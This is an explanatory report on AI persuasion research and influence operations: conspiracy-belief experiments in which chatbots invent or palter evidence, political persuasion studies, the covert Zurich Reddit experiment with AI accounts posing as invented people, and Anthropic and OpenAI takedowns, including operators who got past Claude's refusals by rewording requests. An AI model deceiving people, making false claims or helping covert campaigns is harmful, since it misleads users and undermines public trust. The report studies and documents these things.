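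On average, then, arguing for the truth gave the chatbot no reliable advantage, but it did produce more large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16 percent of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. The promoting chatbot more often persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it.

In the first two experiments, participants also rated the promoting chatbot higher for its arguments, for telling them something new and for being collaborative. They had chosen theories they found partly credible, so they may have been flattered when the chatbot agreed with them. But a pooled analysis of all four experiments in the same paper found slightly higher ratings for the debunking chatbot, and the paper does not explain why, so the preference for the misleading chatbot may not be stable. Participants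 do not seem to have noticed that the promoting chatbot told them more falsehoods, since they rated the two chatbots as about equally unbiased.

### What a correction achieved

Before leaving, everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory read a notice that the AI had probably given them false information, then talked to a second model, which rebutted the false claims one by one. This lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to almost 6 points below its starting level, and by 15.4 points in the second. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 percent to 99 percent after the first conversation, then fell to 10 percent after the second.

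Costello and colleagues take this as good news, and it shows that a chatbot can undo the damage within minutes. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The correcting model had the full transcript of the earlier conversation and the instructions behind it, so it could rebut the specific claims made. A fact-checker who hears about a covert campaign weeks later would have neither, and could not count on reaching the same people. The experiment also doesn't show what happens to a false belief that nobody corrects, because it would have been hard to justify leaving participants with one.

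### Telling the model to stay accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The change barely affected debunking, which still lowered belief by 11 points. Promotion lost almost two-thirds of its effect and raised belief by only 4.6 points.

The effect weakened for two reasons. In about 15 percent of conversations, the model did not make the case for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it once it began to list accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model did make the case, but with only 64 percent of its former effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the conversations in which the model changed sides. From their figures, the split looks more even, because 64 percent of the original 11.9 points is about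 7.6, so weaker arguments alone would account for roughly four of the seven points lost.

This experiment tested one model, and the researchers did not preregister it separately, so they label its results exploratory. Still, the difference between the two directions was large with the instruction. Debunking outperformed promotion by 6.4 points, compared with about 1 point without it.

The instruction did not eliminate the problem, though. The fact-check rated 91 percent of the participants' theories as false, and a model limited mostly to true statements could still make them more believable. It stressed suggestive facts, left out context and placed true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion, which researchers call paltering. In the quarter of the ordinary GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory still raised belief in it by 11.5 points, even though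 someone checking those conversations one claim at a time would find little to object to.

### Believing a theory and posting about it

The fourth experiment also measured willingness to share, because an influence operation usually needs people to pass its stories on. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it, but nobody published anything.

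Debunking lowered the share of participants who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2 points. Promotion had a much smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised the share who would post in favour by between 8 and 9 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and Gemini 3 Pro produced no clear change. Even when the researchers counted only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as promotion did.

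People may be more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, since sharing a false story can embarrass them. If the same holds on real platforms, a chatbot campaign could change many minds while ranking low on the Breakout Scale, which measures only how widely content spreads. Investigators who look for spread would miss most of the campaign's effect.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

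Most political questions are less clear-cut than whether the Moon landing was a hoax, so the conspiracy experiments cannot show how chatbots affect opinions on issues such as housing or taxation. The largest study of that is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), in which 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, with a balance of left-leaning and right-leaning positions. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue before and after a chat of up to ten turns. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

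A conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's policy opinions 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message by the same model did, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Policy opinions therefore seem to revert more than conspiracy beliefs did in the 2024 experiments.

Hackenburg and colleagues then varied the models, their training, their instructions and what they knew about the participant.

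| Change | Added persuasive effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| A newer release of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.50 |
| A second model, trained on past conversations, to pick the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
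| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

The later training that turns a raw model into a product mattered more than the model's size. With help from the second model, a small Llama model that can run on a laptop matched or beat the older GPT-4o. The gain was much smaller for models that companies had already trained heavily, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. The small Llama's performance weakens any plan to control persuasion through the large AI companies.

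Of the eight persuasion strategies, the instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. Storytelling and appeals to what other people think did less well. Framing the argument in terms of the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing both have good records among human campaigners, but they did worse here than a plain instruction to persuade. The number of checkable claims in a conversation best predicted success, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

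### Why personalisation added so little

The small effect of personal information is surprising because much of the concern about AI persuasion is about tailoring messages to individuals. Most scholars agree that such targeting is persuasive, according to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the participants' starting opinions and reasons, and in some cases nine further details such as age, education and party. No method added as much as a full point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had already found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear benefit from interaction, which conflicts with the large gap Hackenburg and colleagues later measured between conversations and written messages.

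Audience analysis could still be harmful. Even without background information about someone, a chatbot can respond to that person's objections, so the experiments compared a tailored conversation with a slightly more tailored one. They also assigned people to conversations at random, whereas a campaign chooses whom to approach. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues pooled their four experiments, the difference between the effects of arguing for and against a theory was 39.1 points among the quarter of people who were easiest to persuade and 17.5 among the quarter who were hardest. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, and political views made no reliable difference. An operator might therefore gain more from finding receptive people than from tailoring arguments to them.

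### False claims in a conversation of twenty

Conversations that contained more information tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample. When they told the newer release of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The newer release was also more persuasive than the older one and 12.5 points less accurate.

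To estimate the effect of a model built purely to persuade, the researchers used the combinations of model, training, instructions and personalisation that they predicted would be most effective. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, against 9.4 in the average condition. The share of inaccurate claims was 29.7 percent, against 16.0 percent on average. If a conversation contains *n* claims and a share *q* of them is inaccurate, the expected number of inaccurate claims is *n* × *q*. For a conversation of 20 claims this gives

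ordinary model: 20 × 0.160 = 3.2

persuasion-optimised model: 20 × 0.297 = 5.9.

Comparing the models over the same number of claims understates the gap, because the optimised conversations averaged 22.1 claims, while the average conversation had 5.6. At those lengths, someone would hear about 6.6 inaccurate claims from the optimised model, roughly seven times the 0.9 they would hear from the ordinary one.

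The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made somewhat more inaccurate claims than when told, as usual, to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. David Rand, who worked on this study and on the conspiracy experiments, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model pushed to make more claims seems to make more mistakes.

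### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), published in *Nature* the same month. They randomly assigned participants to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. Another experiment covered a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

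More than 2,000 people took part in the US presidential experiment. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a model that supported her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The shift was modest but larger than researchers usually find for television-style political advertisements. About a third of it remained more than a month later, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

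The models persuaded mainly with facts and evidence and became less persuasive when the researchers told them to avoid factual claims. Accuracy again did not help predict which conversations persuaded people. Lin and colleagues infer that there were "no substantial persuasive gains associated with attempting to mislead" (quoted in Olejnik 2026, *Weaponising AI*).

In all three countries, models that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than models that supported the opponent, even though both were instructed to be truthful. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), an accompanying commentary, concludes that political persuasion can exploit gaps in what models know. An election authority that allowed campaign chatbots on condition that they stay accurate would therefore be relying on a rule that models follow less well for some parties than for others.

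### Whether arguing with facts is defensive by nature

Persuading people with facts does not automatically pass the method test, whichever side a chatbot takes. Lin and colleagues come close to treating fact-based persuasion as the opposite of manipulation when they contrast models "politely providing relevant facts and evidence" with skilled manipulators who rely on psychological tricks. The contrast is partly right, because someone who changes her mind in response to an argument has at least used her judgement, while someone who gives in to a guilt trip may not have.

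The conspiracy experiments are strong evidence against this. The chatbots promoting conspiracy theories also supplied what looked like facts and evidence, and up to 89 percent of it was false. Participants had no practical way to check a dozen or more claims mid-conversation, so they reasoned normally from the model's false premises and were persuaded much as they would have been by accurate arguments.

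The number of claims a chatbot makes may be a problem even if every claim is true. Hinds and colleagues note that people tend to read fluency and detail as signs of expertise, even when the information is flawed. A model that produces 22 claims in a conversation may persuade partly because the listener cannot evaluate them and takes their number as a sign of a strong case. That would be closer to exploiting a weakness than to giving reasons. None of these experiments separates the effect of the claims' content from the effect of their number. A study could do so by letting participants look up each claim before they rate their beliefs again.

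Olejnik therefore expects effective influence campaigns to present their stories as evidence-heavy policy arguments instead of openly emotional appeals. A moderator who treats a calm tone and plenty of statistics as signs of good faith would then let them through.

Debunking is not automatically defensive either. In the first two conspiracy experiments, the debunking models invented evidence when they were allowed to, and between 4.5 and 11.8 percent of their supporting claims were false. About 2 percent of the theories were rated true, and a model told to argue against any theory it was given would have argued against those too. The harm to a volunteer in an experiment is slight. But a ministry that used such a chatbot against every accusation of secret wrongdoing would eventually use it against an accurate one, which might concern the ministry itself.

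The best defence of fact-based persuasion is that anyone with access to the model can measure the effect of an accuracy constraint. Without guessing at anyone's motives, an auditor could have a model argue for and against a set of claims whose truth is already known, then compare how far each side moves volunteers and how many false statements it makes. For GPT-4o, the gap in persuasion favoured the truth by 6.4 points with the constraint and by about 1 point without it. GPT-5.2 also shows that a company can build something like this constraint into a model so that a customer's instructions do not easily remove it.

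How much an accuracy rule achieves depends on the subject. It weakened the case for conspiracy theories because nearly all of them were false, which left an honest advocate with little material. In the political experiments, inaccurate claims gave no measurable advantage, probably because there are plenty of true things to say for and against most policies. So an accuracy rule should protect people best against false conclusions about matters of fact. It would do much less to stop a covert campaign that uses accurate statistics to push one side of a political dispute, so openness matters more in that case.

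Some evidence suggests that openness does have an effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, with instructions not to fabricate evidence, and was less persuasive when participants saw it as politically biased. People evidently discount an argument when they suspect that its source has an interest, so an operator who expects this has a good reason to conceal that interest.

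### From surveys to ordinary life

It is still uncertain whether any of these effects carry over to real campaigns. Participants had been recruited for a study, and the voters in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) cautions for this reason that the results may not hold in real political settings. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants stayed for seven turns on average, although they could have left after two with the same payment, so they must have found the conversations reasonably interesting. But they had already agreed to take part in a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues think that perhaps the main obstacle to AI persuasion outside the laboratory is getting people who haven't signed up for a study to sit through a long, detailed political conversation.

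Field evidence is only beginning to appear. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues cite a 2025 trial of a chatbot for parents, meant to get more schoolgirls vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Such a trial can measure what people do as well as what they say they believe. In politics, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) goes further than the earlier experiments by comparing models with skilled people. It also cites a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election and a news report about AI in political text messages, which suggests campaigns have begun trying such tools.

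A vaccination chatbot can identify itself to parents and still work. A covert campaign depends on people not knowing who is talking to them or why, so researchers cannot fully reproduce one with participants who have given informed consent.

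## The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

A team at the University of Zurich avoided this problem by not asking for consent. From November 2024 to March 2025, it ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post opinions for debate, without telling the forum's almost four million users. Members award a "delta" (∆) to replies that make them reconsider the opinion they posted, and the researchers used these awards to measure persuasion.

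The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, studied 1,532 comments from an archive that Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release. They report that the Zurich researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March, after the experiment had ended, and that the moderators told the members on 26 April. The Zurich researchers have stayed anonymous. Their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), names no authors, and the university declined to identify them.

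### How the accounts argued

The team's software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the language models received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments, and the writing models received these guesses. In the community-aligned condition, a version of GPT-4o trained on past comments that had earned deltas wrote the replies. For each post, the models produced 16 candidate replies and an AI judge chose the one to post.

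The accounts also posed as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators' post quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed found first-person claims to some identity in 43 percent of the comments, including mundane ones such as "I work in tech". They had a language model label the comments and checked 100 of its decisions. A member of the Zurich team reviewed every comment to keep out harmful ones, so a person saw these claims and allowed them to be posted.

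The instructions for guessing personal traits told the model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. No user had done either, so the model's only evidence of permission was false.

### Six times better than people?

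| Who wrote the reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary members | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The researchers ranked the personalised replies above about 99 percent of the forum's regular commenters and wrote that this came close to thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI. Their evidence is much too weak to support that comparison.

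Random assignment covered only the three AI conditions. The human figure comes from comments ordinary members posted, and the team never had its accounts post replies written by people. Each AI comment was also chosen from 16 drafts, and the accounts could claim any experience that suited the argument, which an honest member could not do. A person willing to lie as freely might also have beaten the average. The researchers checked that topic, readability and speed of reply did not explain the result, but those checks do not separate skill at arguing from the advantage of a made-up biography.

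The accounts had commented on 1,061 posts by the time of the draft. The researchers also excluded every post that someone later deleted, which removed more than half and left 478. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining ones would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. Assuming three groups of about equal size, the AI earned about 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the AI's rate would be roughly 6.6 percent (70 ÷ 1,061). That is about two and a half times the human rate instead of six times, and the same correction might lower the human rate too.

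It is also unclear how many of the posters who awarded deltas were people. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* criticises the study for having no controls for bots or trolls, and the forum's members raised a similar doubt. If a bot wrote the original post, its delta would record one program's response to another. Even a person's delta is awarded publicly, during a debate, and the researchers did not report asking anyone later whether the new opinion had lasted.

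The comparison between generic and personalised replies is sounder because the researchers did randomise it. The gap was 1.2 points, well within the margin of error. So profiling people from their posting histories, the most intrusive part of the experiment, brought no measurable gain, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest one. Hackenburg and colleagues found much the same with volunteers.

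Outsiders cannot recheck the rates. The draft is a short summary written while the experiment was still running, the team never published a full paper, and the public archive does not show which condition each comment belonged to.

### The case for secrecy, and the replies to it

The researchers argued that earlier experiments were too artificial because they relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed. In a message to the moderators, they admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments and apologised, but maintained that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify the violation. They also considered the setting ethical because the forum's members ask for arguments against their own views.

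One of the researchers' findings does depend on secrecy. They reported that no member suggested an AI might have written the accounts' comments. Testing volunteers who expect an AI would not show how often unsuspecting people notice one.

The members had asked for arguments, but they also got false testimony. DuhChappers, a moderator, told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to help researchers who ask first, and that this team had manipulated members instead of observing data. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum itself. She asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't.

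Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the team's conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. In Switzerland, the ethicist Peter Kirchschläger said that scientific curiosity does not justify deceiving and manipulating people in a public space, according to Synopsis, which collected the Swiss press coverage.

### When researchers may deceive people

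Ethics committees sometimes allow research without consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says she would first check that the risk is no greater than those of daily life, that no other method could answer the question, and that the knowledge is worth the loss of consent. As soon as possible after the study, the researchers have to tell people what happened and why, and let them withdraw their data. Research inside a community also needs permission from whoever looks after it, just as a study in a school needs the school's permission.

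Hurst thinks the invented trauma counsellor alone probably disqualified the Zurich study as low-risk. The members learned of the experiment about six weeks after it had ended, when the researchers had already analysed the data. The design flaws also weaken the ethical case for the study, because its comparison could not isolate the AI's skill and so produced less knowledge to weigh against the deception. Hurst admits that she might not have foreseen the invented identities if she had been on the committee. But she would have insisted on a proper debriefing and on the moderators' permission, which would at least have given them a chance to ask what the accounts would write.

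### The committee's advice and the later rules

The researchers wrote in their draft that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had found the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the team did not follow it. According to Pursuit, the committee had approved arguments based on people's values, and the team never sought approval for the switch to personalised replies.

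The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. At first it defended publication and told the moderators that the project "yields important insights" and that the risks were minimal. The researchers soon decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they apologised and permanently stopped using the data.

The university also promised a stricter review process, in which the committee would coordinate with online communities before an experiment begins. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), guidance for applicants issued that September, requires researchers to explain any deception immediately after they finish collecting data and, if they collected it covertly, to get each person's written consent afterwards. The faculty's self-assessment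 form, *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), asks whether a study might conflict with the norms of the platform its participants use, and explains that respecting those norms often means working with the community's representatives.

Neither document shows when the faculty adopted these rules, so some may predate the scandal. They also allow researchers to depart from a community's rules if they weigh and justify the ethical implications, and the checklist only recommends that researchers with a doubtful answer apply to the committee. The Zurich team believed it had a justification, so the requirement to give one might not have stopped the experiment.

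### Asking the same question with permission

OpenAI has tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, which the moderators compared favourably with the Zurich team's method. Testing on a closed copy deceives nobody on the forum. But the people who wrote the old posts cannot answer or award a delta, so someone else has to judge whether a reply would have convinced them.

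Live conversations with volunteers solve that problem. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants gave informed consent and then talked to either a person or an AI without being told which, while a control group discussed a neutral topic. This provides the fair human comparison that the Zurich study lacked. Volunteers can also agree to hear falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants were warned in the consent form that information might be inaccurate. However, such studies don't reproduce the forum, with its regular members and audience, or the natural behaviour of people who don't know they are in a study.

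*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 in another group. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy.

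Every author on r/ChangeMyView has asked for a debate, so even accurate success rates from there would reveal little about persuasion where people haven't. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is also limited because it covered one issue that few people feel strongly about and paid participants to keep talking to the chatbot. Participants also knew they were using an AI, so the experiment could not measure what a false human identity adds.

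Some researchers still experiment on Reddit without consent but make the intervention milder. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), accounts gave awards to users and disclosed this purpose in their profiles. The researchers plan to explain the experiment in a public post when they publish, because they consider private messages unworkable. This design preserves natural behaviour, but it tests awards instead of arguments, and users are notified too late to withdraw their data before publication.

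None of the study designs that require consent can show whether unsuspecting forum members would notice an invented person. To test this, researchers could ask the moderators to admit a few accounts with harmless identities for a short time, then tell everyone involved and delete the data of anyone who objects. The members would still not have consented in advance, and the moderators might well refuse. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article suggested asking members beforehand whether they would accept deceptive posts for research in general, and suspected most would say no. If they did, the question would have to go unanswered on that forum.

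### A protective purpose and the four tests

The Zurich team wanted to warn people about covert AI persuasion, and its draft urges platforms to build better detection. But the team's accounts completely failed the test of openness because they hid both the AI and the researchers behind it. They also failed the truth test whenever a comment included made-up personal experiences, even if the rest of it was accurate.

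The method test gives a more mixed result. The accounts offered reasons to people who had asked for them, which is better than exploiting a fear. But many of those reasons relied on invented personal experiences. Readers can't check a stranger's claim to have been raped the way they can check a statistic, and most people would feel cruel for trying.

Unlike a town, a forum has moderators who decide who may take part and on what terms, so the moderators had the authority to admit the researchers. The researchers would still have needed to debrief any members they deceived, as Hurst describes. The Zurich team had permission from neither the moderators nor the members.

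Before the researchers came forward, a Reddit investigator who linked the accounts would have found a hidden group posing as about thirty invented people. This fits the usual definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and the posts would not have revealed that the group worked at a university.

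## What Anthropic and OpenAI found when they investigated suspicious accounts

The company that supplied the language model can see more than a Reddit investigator could, because its staff can read the instructions that produced a comment, sometimes before anyone posts it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both have teams that look for covert influence operations among their users, close the accounts they find and publish some of the cases.

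Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine such operations, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Governments, state media, political activists and private firms ran them. Social media companies usually discover a campaign once its posts are circulating, whereas an AI company may see people choosing targets and drafting the material. At that stage, however, defensive and offensive work look much the same. Once an operation goes live, Anthropic can no longer observe it directly, and its investigators depend on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies.

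### A counter-disinformation tool with a thousand fake accounts

In the case Anthropic calls GTG-84005, the operators presented their platform as a tool for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation. This description was plausible because a genuine monitoring company might also map public concerns by constituency, collect local news, track suspicious accounts on a dashboard and keep files on people who spread falsehoods.

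The operators used Claude to help build something resembling each of these. They combined census and electoral data with millions of voter records to find divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. They used dashboards to manage about 1,000 fake accounts on X and count the likes and views the accounts produced. They fed the news they collected to an invented outlet, Malaysia Pulse, which published rewritten articles under made-up bylines. Some of the articles came from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media, with the origin removed. The files accused an opposition politician and civil-society organisations of wrongdoing that the operators had made up.

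Anthropic's detection systems flagged the account, and its investigators then mapped the websites, servers and social media accounts connected to it. This led them to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to the platform. The operators advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem" in their documentation. Investigators also saw a request for one million artificial views on the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister, though Anthropic does not say that he or his office knew about it.

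The fake accounts and artificial views are better evidence of offensive persuasion than the voter profiles. Political parties in many countries profile voters, but detecting fake engagement doesn't require creating it on a live platform. The operators also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. A signed contract would have made the platform look official, and an investigator who checked only the authority test might have looked no further. But the contract would not have justified the fake voters, because a regulator's authority to monitor disinformation doesn't include permission to create them.

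Claude refused some of the operators' requests completely or in part. It identified one of the fabricated files as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly evoked a psychological operation. After refusals, the operators reworded their requests in milder terms and continued their work. The refusals probably slowed parts of that work, but Claude's role ended only when Anthropic closed the account.

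The platform had little measurable reach. Anthropic placed it in category two of the Breakout Scale and found no evidence that its content had spread into any real community. The operators' dashboard showed figures in the millions for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them. Even if the figures were correct, they would not show how many people saw the content, because the platform was built to manufacture views.

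### Dark Clark's internal reports

A much more successful operation used its AI model mainly for office work. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a group in Russia that ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. OpenAI named the operation Dark Clark. It mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, but also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

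The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

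The paperwork covered wages, hiring and dismissals at the center, so OpenAI concluded that the operators probably controlled the center rather than just watched it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). It also revealed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*).

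The center's staff in Latin America apparently did not know that they were working for Russians. According to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026), they produced much of the center's original research in good faith, and OpenAI found more than 60 articles. If one of these researchers had asked ChatGPT to edit an accurate article on the Indian diaspora, both the request and the article would have passed the tests of truth and method. The deception was about who owned the center, and the researcher would have been deceived too.

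OpenAI rated Dark Clark category five, the highest level it has reported for any operation it disrupted. Most campaigns it tracks stay in categories one and two. The evidence of impact consists largely of fact-checks and official denials. In May 2026, during protests in Bolivia, the operators released a faked recording in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The government publicly denied the claim. In Peru, the operators posed as education officials and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as Nazi. Peruvian and Polish media ran stories about the events, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one.

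A denial does not show how many people believed the rumour, and DiResta (2026) cautions in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that the effect of such campaigns on public opinion is still uncertain. The operators' reports are even weaker evidence, because in some of them the operators exaggerated successes or took credit for events that the group had not caused. The claim that some schools complied and sent back photographs comes from these reports, but OpenAI independently confirmed that the articles had appeared.

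The operation with the highest rating therefore did little of its visible AI work on propaganda. A filter for deceptive posts alone would have missed most of its use of ChatGPT, because internal reports are written for superiors rather than the public.

### A plan refused and a status report edited

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user who asked for both a campaign plan and help with paperwork. OpenAI linked the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user wanted to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister and had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, which relied on fake accounts.

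About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same operation. The work it described followed most of the rejected plan, and according to the report, the operators had launched a set of hashtags. OpenAI's investigators searched for the hashtags and found posts from late October onwards that matched the report's description, though OpenAI's models did not seem to have written them.

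ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, but it went ahead without ChatGPT's help. Social media companies seem to have done more to hinder it, because the user recorded that they had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. The remaining posts reached almost no one. By late November, the most popular video OpenAI found on one YouTube channel had four views.

The status reports that ChatGPT edited supplied most of OpenAI's evidence about the operation. They described thousands of fake accounts, at least hundreds of staff and the use of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on local machines. Better prose in a status report adds little to a campaign, though one might call the editing a failure of OpenAI's safeguards, since ChatGPT had just declined to plan the same operation. The operators could have edited the reports privately with their local models, so a refusal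 would have hardly hindered them, and OpenAI might have learned much less.

The user's reports also covered the harassment of Chinese dissidents, including a fake obituary for a living man. According to the reports, some targets had posted less or given up altogether. OpenAI could neither prove nor disprove many of these claims, but it found online activity that closely matched several of them, including the obituary. Of more than 50,000 posts that one unit counted, fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments. But a threat only has to reach the person it is meant to frighten, so the Breakout Scale is a poor guide to this kind of harm.

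### State media under its own name

The earlier cases were fairly easy to judge once investigators had the evidence, because they involved hidden sponsors and invented people. Anthropic's case GTG-24015 is harder. The users of four accounts had Claude do editorial work for Russian state media, including RT, Sputnik and the news agency RIA Novosti. Some of this work appeared under the outlets' own names. For example, a post on Sputnik Africa's X account matched Claude's text exactly.

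This post passes the openness test, at least for its publisher, because a reader who sees Sputnik's name can find out that the Russian state owns it. The use of Claude must have been a violation for another reason, and that reason differs between the accounts.

A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into articles in Russian. Several outlets then repeated the same story, so it seemed independently confirmed. The same person also amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Spreading fabricated claims fails the truth test, whatever the byline. Repeating one story across outlets also fails the openness test, though less obviously, because readers mistake one source for several even if each outlet discloses its owner.

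Another user, a contractor with links to Russia, worked under a Sputnik producer, writing articles for Sputnik's Spanish service and posts for a supposedly independent Telegram channel. Sputnik published the articles under its own name, but the Telegram posts were covert because they presented Sputnik's political line as local commentary.

The most difficult account belonged to an employee of a state-owned outlet who used Claude to write headlines, captions and voiceover scripts for live television. The material came from Russian newswires, the defence ministry and the foreign intelligence service, and at least one piece went on air. Anthropic mentions no specific falsehood in the employee's work and no attempt to hide the broadcaster's identity from viewers.

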